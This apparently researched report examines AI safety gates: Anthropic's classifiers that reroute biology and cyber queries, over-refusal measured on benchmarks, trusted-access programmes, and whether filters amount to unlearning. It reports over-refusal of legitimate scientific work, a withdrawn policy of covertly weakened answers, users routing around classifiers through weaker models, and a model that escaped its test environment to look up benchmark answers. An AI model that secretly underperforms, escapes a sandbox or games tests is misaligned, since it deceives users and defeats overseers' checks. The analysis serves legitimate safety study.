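Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of queries related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was going further because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. One of its tests used Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. The model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. It did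 better than specialised protein models, although nobody had trained it for the task. Gene therapists need such predictions, but someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same ability.

The announcement estimated that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and Fortune (2026) repeated the figure as at least 95% of sessions without rerouting. A session can contain many queries, so the estimate isn't comparable with a flag rate of 0.05% of queries. If every session had ten queries and 5% of sessions contained a flag, between 0.5% and 5% of queries would be flagged, depending on how many flags each of those sessions contained. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a higher figure of 8%, but that is a share of benchmark tasks, many of them scientific. None of these averages shows how often biologists are affected, because a gate can block nearly every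 biology question and still affect less than 5% of sessions if few sessions involve biology.

A single flag can also affect later answers. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request can then trigger the gate again. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user didn't write can cause a flag. Our virology student could upload a reading list, ask an unrelated question about statistics, and lose the stronger model because of a title on the list.

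Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, acknowledged to Fortune that the safeguards might block some benign requests at first. Developers complained about the interventions through the summer. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes queries between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His business benefits when customers use several models, so his account is weak evidence of how many left. The trade publication pharmaphorum noted in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* that it was awkward to promote drug discovery at the launch while a gate rerouted questions about biology and chemistry.

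The problem affected more than one model. In spring 2026, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reviewed AI and biology, including coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let biologists run specialised software by describing what they want. It concluded from interviews that safeguards on these agents often restrict benevolent use (NTI, 2026). Because this conclusion rests on interviews, it doesn't provide a false-positive rate.

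### A restriction that users could not see

The strongest protest concerned a different subject, help with advanced AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests. According to the paragraph, Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to certain kinds of these requests, such as help building the systems used to train large models, without notifying users. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

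Critics included safety researchers who usually side with the company. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the limits would also hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Within a day of the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

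Hiding a block gives attackers less to learn from, but it also prevents users from reporting mistakes or taking the question elsewhere. In the illustration of 10 million daily queries, a flag rate of 0.03% means 3,000 altered answers a day. People working in the field would have reason to doubt many more, because they couldn't tell whether a poor answer came from the gate or from the model's own limits, so the low flag rate considerably understates the harm to legitimate users.

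Openly blocking queries drew milder criticism. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### What the updates changed

Anthropic narrowed the gate in stages:

| Model or update | Newly allowed | Still sent to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | | Most biology and chemistry, and much of cybersecurity |
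| Biology update, August 2026 | Everyday health questions, lab results, teaching, more clinical work | Virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Finding software vulnerabilities | Life-science research and development, penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws |

For the August update, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's list of blocked and allowed subjects with detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85% in its tests. It deliberately kept a safety margin, so the gate still blocks some queries that are very probably harmless.

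The student's question about measles should now reach Fable 5, but her question about laboratory methods in a transmission study probably still won't. The average doesn't show this difference. Suppose that of 100 fallbacks before the update, 85 were everyday questions and 15 were professional ones. Allowing all the everyday questions would reduce fallbacks by 85% but wouldn't help virologists with their professional questions.

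Anthropic has also described the 85% reduction in two ways. The August post applied it to all biology-related fallbacks, whereas *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to a narrower group, benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither gives the rate before or after, so readers can't work out how often the gate still interrupts users.

The same announcement reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards in Claude Code. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't show that the classifier became 60% better at telling attackers from defenders.

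### One model with two sets of safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, so a difference between their scores on a test indicates how much the public safeguards reduce performance. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks. The company attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The standard error on this benchmark was about four percentage points for the September models, so a gap of 0.7 points is too small to give a precise measure of the reduction. The September versions differed more on a test of agentic coding, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

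For most work, then, the gate does legitimate users little harm. The comparison is less informative for cybersecurity and protein design, where the gate matters most, because Anthropic's table gives only the Mythos scores. Fable's scores in those areas would depend on whether the tester allowed a weaker model to answer.

The loss to a user from a rerouted query depends on the gap between the two models, and that gap has grown for biologists without special access. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model in the Opus line, has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. It therefore sends queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, as Fable 5.1 does. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 scored 29.0%, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The benchmark covers more than dual-use biology (work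 that could help or harm), so the 46-point gap is only a rough guide. But if Opus 5 remains the fallback, users will lose more from each flag as stronger models are released, even if the gate makes no more mistakes.

### How the gate affected independent tests

Benchmark organisations were among the first legitimate users to have trouble with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they had to choose between testing the model alone and testing the service customers would receive. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced an answer.

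Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the combined system scored 93.18% and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. The gate must therefore have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions, the share Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused. Vals AI also found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Yet its overall index, which covers many subjects, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

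These results are among the clearest public measurements of over-refusal, although nobody designed the tests to measure it. Exam questions give an attacker very little, so most of the refusals were presumably false positives. The effect on users also depended heavily on what the gate did with a flagged question. A student who got the fallback would hardly have noticed a loss on these questions, but one using software without a fallback would have got no answer to more than a third of them.

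The weaker model seems to be a poorer substitute on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of such tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. On tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, sometimes midway, the pass rate was 17.6%, though these tasks may have been harder. Testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but the combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, so the two figures probably measure different things.

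The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions. Anthropic uses the stored data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. A gate that examines whole accounts needs a record like this, so it can burden users even when it never flags them.

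These difficulties also affect anyone deciding whether a model is safe or worth buying. An outside tester can measure the gated service, but Anthropic can retune the gate the following week, and the results are then out of date.

### Trusted access

A better classifier reduces false positives by scoring queries more accurately. Trusted access instead reduces the chance that the asker means harm, which earlier sections called r. In the illustration, r is one in 5,000 on the sensitive subject, which is high enough to justify blocking. If vetting excluded nine in ten dangerous askers and admitted legitimate ones, r among the verified users would fall to about one in 50,000. By the same rule, the developer should then let their queries through, even though the queries' wording and scores haven't changed.

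Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified life-science organisations access to the company's most capable models for their own research and development. The biology safeguards are more permissive for these users, but all other safeguards stay in place, so a vaccine company's researchers can't use the programme to write software exploits.

The programme started late and small. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to gain access within weeks, but it didn't announce the first participants, enrolled in partnership with the US government, until August. In the same announcement, it offered discounts to principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, who could add their lab members, and credits of up to $50,000 per research project. But biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models, so the discounts didn't give those whose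 work the gate covered the capability they lacked. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although Anthropic was working with the government to extend access abroad.

Our virology student would probably be left out, because she has no organisation to verify and her coursework isn't an organisation's research and development. A university might obtain access for its laboratories and still use the public model for teaching. Independent researchers and foreign institutes face similar obstacles, and small companies may struggle with the paperwork. Organisations with strict confidentiality rules could object to the 30-day data retention, though Anthropic has developed a system that keeps the stored data under the customer's control, and it lets eligible customers avoid retention until that system is ready.

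Security professionals have a more developed route. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026), Anthropic introduced three levels of access so that a team can apply for the one that suits its work. It also acknowledged that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work", even after the September changes. Approval can therefore determine whether the model is useful to defenders at all. This gives large security firms an advantage over a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, unless the volunteer can pass the same checks.

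Vetting mostly benefits the users it admits, because almost all of the public gate's remaining flags would still be false. If verified users sent half of the 50,000 sensitive queries and the gate stopped flagging those queries, daily flags might fall from 5,000 to 2,500. At most ten would still be correct, so the false share would fall only from 99.8% to 99.6%.

### When a flag is a mistake

In some biological research, only the laboratory knows which queries are legitimate, so outsiders can't tell which flags are mistakes. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that might support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not name the institutions or claim that anyone intended harm.

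In the first case, the gate blocked help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Such work can support vaccine development, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the research would take place at a military institute. That affiliation was part of why Anthropic investigated further, even though the gate had already blocked the requests.

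The second case concerned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker Claude models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. In the third case, someone used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, had mostly therapeutic goals, and went ahead largely unimpeded.

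The same decisions can be right or wrong depending on what the research was for:

| Case | What the gate did | If the work was benign | If it served a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant | Blocked the requests | False positive | Hit |
| Bird flu experiments | Left only weaker models available | False positive, with partial help | Hit, with partial help |
| Poxvirus grant | Allowed the work | Correct pass | Miss |
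| Venom and toxin projects | Allowed most of the work | Correct pass | Miss |

Calculating a false-positive rate from such cases requires deciding what the scientists intended. An expert quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* found the military connection concerning but said it was unknown whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, and the scientists themselves may not know. The threat report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

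Anthropic uses a more practical definition, counting a classifier's flag as a false positive when the content is outside the scope the company has decided to block. Dual-use virology is inside that scope, so a flag on a vaccine researcher's question about it counts as correct even if her work is legitimate. The Fable help page can therefore advise against using the model for professional biology research and also list biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, without contradiction. Anthropic also cites those low rates to explain why it charges customers for some biology requests that the gate blocks before any output, so the researcher may pay for a refusal that the company's statistics don't count as a mistake.

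A developer could avoid some of this confusion by publishing two rates: how often the gate flags content outside its scope, which would measure classifier error, and how often it flags verified professionals doing their normal work, which would measure the policy's burden on legitimate users. Neither requires knowing the intent behind each query. Whether a block was reasonable would then depend on the likelihood and severity of harm that the developer could estimate at the time, rather than on a motive that might never be known.

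The threat report supports trusted access, which Anthropic also sells, and the company chose the cases from evidence that outsiders can't inspect. The microbiologist Susan Monarez, one of the outside experts who saw the report before publication, thought it provided real-world support for worries about covert use. But *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't treat the cases as signs of an imminent threat. The company searched 30 days of activity by users chosen for suspicion because of their links to institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and apparently legitimate.

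The company's main conclusion, that a classifier alone can't separate beneficial from harmful work, seems sound despite its commercial interest. Information about the account and its institution can help, but it can also make a researcher's nationality or employer count against her. Several of the accounts lost access because their users had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, which is a different offence from trying to build a weapon.

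Strict blocks can also push users to other models. The platform in the chikungunya case used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. If those models answer equally well, the block prevents little harm and does little more than inconvenience legitimate researchers. It also leaves Anthropic knowing less about what the dangerous users are doing.

### What removal would cost the same people

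Removing knowledge from a model takes it away from every user, including a vaccine researcher the developer has thoroughly vetted. Anthropic can serve Fable and Mythos from one underlying model by changing the safeguards. After unlearning or data filtering, a developer would need a second model for trusted users, or a design such as the gated database described earlier.

The two costs can be compared for an average legitimate query on a sensitive subject. Let v be the share of such queries that come from exempt, verified users, f the share of the rest that the gate flags, d the share of an answer's value lost when a weaker model gives it, and m the average share of value lost through removal. Then

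cost of gate = (1 − v) × f × d

cost of removal = m

Suppose the gate flags every query on the subject, 30% of queries come from verified users, who bypass the gate, and the weaker model's answers are half as useful. Users then lose 0.7 × 1 × 0.5, or 35%, of the value. If a better classifier flags only one query in ten, the loss falls to 3.5%.

For crude removal, m can be much higher. After correction for guessing, Thaker and colleagues' virology scores show that RMU destroyed about 97% of what Zephyr-7B knew about the subject, while their input filter withheld about 15%. On those figures, students would lose less from even a gate that rerouted every virology question than from RMU, provided the weaker model gave reasonable answers. They would lose less from a more precise removal than from either version of the gate if the removal deleted one dangerous procedure and lowered the value of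 other virology answers by only 2%. The pretraining filter in *Deep Ignorance* left general knowledge nearly intact, but we can't infer m for a working virologist from that result.

The formula leaves out some advantages of removal. A developer that removes the knowledge doesn't need to verify users' identities and has less reason to store their questions. It also won't wrongly flag a student as suspicious, or switch her to another model because of a stray phrase in an uploaded file. Removal also applies to people who reach the model through resellers or stolen accounts, as some users in the threat report did.

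On the other hand, mistakes from removing knowledge are harder for users to detect and correct. With a visible fallback, the student knows that a different model answered, so she can report the flag or look elsewhere. An unlearned model may give her a worse or invented answer without notice, much like the hidden restriction that Anthropic abandoned after a day. Anthropic took two months after the launch to rewrite and retrain its biology classifier, whereas the student might finish her course before a developer could replace a model that had lost too much virology.

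## Whether filters are mistaken for finished removal

Users who see only a chatbot's answers often can't tell whether a filter is blocking knowledge or the model lacks it, and regulators and customers can assume that filtered knowledge is gone. This worry combines three claims. There is good evidence that tests can't distinguish a filter from removal, mixed evidence that developers describe filters as removal, and almost no evidence that having a filter weakens efforts to remove the knowledge.

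### What a test of answers can show

Researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model and checking whether the unwanted material still appears, as Bogen and colleagues point out, instead of examining its parameters. Let S be the complete system, gate included, and Q the set of test questions. The score is then

score = average of grade(S(q)) over all q in Q

This formula does not depend on the weights, so an unlearned model and an untouched model behind a gate get the same score if they give the same answers to every question in Q. The gate only has to recognise the test's questions. AegisLLM scored 25.4% on hazardous biology this way, by guessing at nearly every question it flagged, and the simple filters in *Guardrail Baselines* could imitate unlearning for the same reason.

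A model can also fail a test of its answers even though its developer removed the data. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training set has no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because he appears in personal photographs among the licensed pictures. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example about privacy, in which a developer retrains a model without one person's records and a user then types in that person's age and address. The model may correctly infer the person's illness from what it learned about similar people.

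Some benchmarks try to avoid these problems by comparing the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the data. The comparison depends on what the developer decided to leave out, such as whether removing Spiderman includes removing photographs of children in Spiderman costumes. Training is also partly random, for example in the order of the documents, so two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt differently. A tester needs several retrained models to know how much difference is normal.

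A good score on such a test is evidence that the system suppressed the material when people asked for it in the ways tested. Showing that the material was removed from the training data or the weights requires other evidence, such as a record of the documents used, or tests of the model with the gate off and after retraining.

### Where removal ends and suppression begins

Bogen and colleagues reserve "removal" for methods that keep chosen data from influencing the model. They class most unlearning of language models as suppression, even when it changes the weights rather than adding a filter.

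| Method | What the developer changes | Class | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The training data | Removal | A record of the data used |
| Structural removal | The data, with a training procedure designed to reduce later retraining | Removal | The same record, plus the procedure |
| Approximate removal | Often the existing weights | Approximates removal | A proof of similarity to a retrained model, under stated assumptions |
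| Further training that steers answers | The existing weights | Suppression | Tests of answers |
| Input and output filters | The system around the model | Suppression | Tests of answers |

Structural removal has to be planned before training, so it doesn't work on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. The approximate methods with proofs mostly come from older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers, and don't transfer easily to language models. Developers who want to change a finished language model are therefore mostly left with the methods in the last two rows.

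RMU belongs in the fourth row, just above the filters. The retraining experiments support that placement, as does the finding that a few "cover layers" may hide knowledge that survives elsewhere in the network. Treating a low score after RMU as proof of removal is much the same mistake as treating a filter that way. Unlike a filter, though, unlearning stays with the weights when somebody copies them, at least until that person retrains the model.

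Even the first row supports a narrower claim than it seems to. A developer can remove a list of documents, but dangerous knowledge isn't confined to such a list. Bogen and colleagues note that someone can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and few people would want a model that doesn't know high-school chemistry. An auditor could check whether a developer removed particular documents, but it is much harder to check whether the developer removed the ability to design toxic molecules, because nobody can say exactly which data that ability comes from.

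### When controlling the answers is enough

Thaker and colleagues argued that the distinction between filtering and removal doesn't matter when users outside the company have only API access and can't reach the weights. Bogen and colleagues partly agree, since they think output suppression is often what interested parties really care about.

European privacy law offers a precedent in a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on how widely Google had to hide search results about people who invoke the "right to be forgotten". Google had to suppress the links in the versions of its search engine for EU member states, but it didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. The court required measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in those countries from finding the links by searching for the person's name. An imperfect gate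 on a chatbot could meet a similar standard. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge such a gate by how hard it is to extract the suppressed information, which red-team tests measure.

The reply fails when the complaint isn't about the model's answers. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Many researchers assume that this right extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues say the question is still open. If a person objects because a company trained a model on her records without consent, blocking her name in the chatbot doesn't address her objection. Retraining without her records might, even if the new model can still guess things about her.

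Requests for correction are even harder for a gate to satisfy. Virginia's privacy law, for example, gives people a right to correct their data as well as delete it. A filter can stop a chatbot from stating a false date of birth, but it doesn't replace the false date in the model with the true one. In principle, the developer could retrain the model on corrected records.

Bogen and colleagues leave aside the question of whether, under copyright law, a model's weights can themselves count as a copy of a work. If they can, a filter can't undo the infringement, because the copy stays on the developer's machines however few people see it. If they can't, the dispute is mostly about the model's outputs, and a filter addresses it directly.

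For dangerous knowledge, the reply is sound as long as the API remains the only way to access the model. That can change if the developer publishes or sells the weights, or if someone steals them. A safety case that relies on a gate should therefore state who holds the weights and what would happen to the gate if others obtained them.

### What developers and researchers call their filters

The word "unlearning" blurs the distinction between filtering and removal, at least in research. Bogen and colleagues note that it is now common to count filters as machine unlearning, although filters arguably unlearn nothing. Turani and colleagues, for instance, call their gate and steering method "inference-time machine unlearning" in their title. They describe the mechanism openly, so a specialist wouldn't be misled, but a legislator who reads only the title might be.

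Policy documents have used similar language. Bogen and colleagues quote the interim scientific report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which said that unlearning can "help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones useful for making weapons. The Center for AI Safety went further, claiming that unlearning takes hazardous knowledge out of a model "altogether". Both statements are about changes to the weights, so they are evidence that people oversell unlearning, not that they present filters as removal.

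There is little sign in the records of deployed systems that filters are mistaken for finished removal. Anthropic describes its classifiers as safeguards, tells users when a weaker model has taken over, and says that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. A reader of those statements would not conclude that Fable has lost its knowledge of virology. OpenAI similarly describes its monitors as monitors rather than as a form of removal.

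The closest case is the hidden limit on Fable 5's help with AI development, because a user who received a weakened answer would naturally have concluded that the model couldn't give a better one. But Anthropic had disclosed the limit in the system card and soon promised to make it visible. This was also a single, short-lived case, so it doesn't establish a general practice.

Bogen and colleagues warn that deleting someone's training data may also create a false impression that the model can no longer produce the information. A person who receives a letter confirming deletion may stop checking what the chatbot says about her. An honest account of a filter could be more useful to her than a true statement about deletion that doesn't mention the model may still produce the information.

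### Whether a filter weakens the effort to remove

Nobody seems to have measured whether developers spend less on removal once they have a working gate. A researcher would need spending or staffing records from before and after a gate went live, and preferably the same records from similar developers without a gate. Companies rarely publish such records.

Part of the effect would be reasonable. In the invented results given earlier for a two-by-two experiment, removal cut attackers' success by 60 percentage points without a gate, but the expected cut with a gate was only 6 points. A developer who trusts those figures has good reason to spend less on removal.

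The calculation changes if the weights might escape. Let w be the chance that attackers get the model without its gate. The expected gain from removal, in points, is

gain = (1 − w) × 6 + w × 60

With w at 10%, the gain is 11.4 points, almost twice the gain with no risk of escape. A developer who leaves w out will therefore spend too little. The figure of 60 also depends on the removal surviving the attackers' retraining, and unlearning often doesn't.

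Filters can interfere with removal more directly, because a filter may have to keep what it blocks, as GUARD does. Bogen and colleagues point out that an output filter for Spiderman probably needs training on pictures of Spiderman, so the whole system keeps the information even if the image generator has lost it. Facebook faced the same tension before anyone discussed unlearning for chatbots, when it asked people to upload intimate images to a separate tool so that it could recognise copies and stop them from spreading without consent.

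Legal deadlines also favour filters. California, for example, gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. A developer can add a name to a blocklist in an afternoon, but retraining a large model for each request would be prohibitively expensive. The developer could instead collect requests, leave out all the affected records at the next retraining, and rely on the filter until then. But once the filter satisfies the person who complained, nothing in this arrangement forces the developer to retrain.

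Bogen and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators judge companies by reasonable effort rather than perfect results. In their example, a regulator might expect a company both to remove specific training data and to suppress related output. That rule would keep some pressure on companies to remove the data. A regulator that accepted a filter alone would create the incentive that critics worry about.

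### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removal without a gate

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on its own gate to restrict access, because the gate doesn't go with them. Moonshot AI faced this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stages of training that build skills such as coding. The company first offered the model through its own apps and API and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

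According to AsiaOne, developers are less able to monitor use or update safeguards once their model files are widely distributed. Businesses that build on the model can add their own filters, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

Moonshot therefore changed the model's training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the launch, that the company had seen the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security data at both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

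It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program in a closed test environment. Constantin reports scores for Kimi K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek as well:

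| Model | Tasks solved | The same score out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference from the percentages. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, and any test with fewer than 220 tasks that could produce all four must have a multiple of 21 tasks. If the test had 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks. Two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in three. With 210 tasks, the same percentages would be strong evidence that the removal worked. The rise from Kimi K3 is too large to be due to chance in either case.

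Taken at face value, the scores show that removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The new model gained 47.7 points, and it would have gained 57.2 without the cuts. A headline about reduced hacking skills is accurate if the comparison is with a version that Moonshot never released. The new model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which people could already download.

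Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless. AsiaOne quotes the company as aiming to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By the company's own figures, the cuts moved the model from just above DeepSeek's to just below it, though that could be a difference of a single task. Moonshot also said that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

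This claim about relative risk has a weakness. The closed models in the comparison can be protected by gates and account monitoring, but a downloaded copy of Kimi has neither. An attacker could therefore get more practical help from the weaker open model than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request. A fairer comparison would keep the closed models' safeguards on.

Neither AsiaOne nor Maier mentions a test of whether retraining restores the lost ability. Such a test would be informative because the resistance to retraining that O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to Moonshot's model. O'Brien's team trained from scratch on filtered data, whereas Moonshot started from Kimi K3 and withheld material from later stages, so its model could still build on whatever K3 had already learned about security.

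Retraining would be expensive. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance* have. But many attackers wouldn't need to retrain, because there is little to restore in a model that already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

Outsiders can now check much of this. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American government institutes tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Running the same test on K3.1 Pro would replace the company's own benchmark with an outside one. Testers should control the model's internet access, since Constantin reports that K3 once escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Only Moonshot can repeat the comparison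 with the uncut version, unless it shares those weights too.

Moonshot has no gate on the downloaded model and put effort into removal, which fits the idea that having a filter weakens removal efforts. But this is a single case with other explanations. Once the company had decided to publish the weights, removal was one of the few options left. The week before the launch, China had also proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware, which may have made caution more attractive.

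### Disclosures that would prevent the confusion

A developer can make the difference between a filter and removal visible by publishing the system's score with the gate on, with the gate off, and with the gate off after retraining. The table shows three invented systems that look the same to a user, tested on hazardous questions with four options each:

| System | Gate on | Gate off | Gate off, after retraining |
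|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in front of an unchanged model | 26% | 65% | 66% |
| Gate in front of shallow unlearning | 26% | 27% | 62% |
| Gate in front of lasting removal | 26% | 27% | 31% |

The first column gives the score that is usually made public. The second shows whether a model relies entirely on its gate, and the third shows whether unlearning has only hidden the knowledge.

Testers who turn off the gate also have to turn off everything else around the model that affects its answers. A hidden instruction to avoid the subject, or a fallback to a weaker model, would lower the score and make the weights seem to contain less knowledge of the subject than they do. As in the two-by-two experiment, the questions should also require written answers.

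Results after retraining mean little unless the developer reports the amount and kind of data used, since the amount differed by a factor of 600 between the tests of GRAM and *Deep Ignorance*. The developer should also retrain a model that never had the knowledge, where one exists, to separate knowledge that comes back from knowledge the retraining teaches. The result after retraining is probably the most important figure for a model with published weights. When a model is available only through an API that doesn't let outsiders fine-tune it, the result matters mainly if the weights leak.

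A developer should publish the gate's miss rate and flag rate at the same threshold. If the developer also uses removal, the miss rate should cover the questions that the modified model still answers. The developer should also report the flag rate separately for people who work in the sensitive field.

Some of these figures already exist. Moonshot published a comparison showing what removal did to a model with no gate, which few developers have done. Anthropic's scores for Fable and Mythos show part of what a gate does to an otherwise identical model. Maier suggests that other developers, open and closed, could publish the same comparison as Moonshot. For a closed model, the table could also include the gate's effect.

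Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold test results. From a high score with the gate off, a thief could learn how useful the stolen weights would be, and attackers could use miss rates broken down by topic to choose which topics to target. A developer could publish the overall figures and give the detailed ones to outside evaluators under an agreement. It would also need to date the results and repeat the tests after changes to the system.

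People who ask a company to delete their data need a simpler disclosure. The company could tell them whether their records are still in the training set, whether the current model was trained on those records, and whether a filter blocks answers about them. Someone who learns that only the filter is in place can decide whether that is enough.
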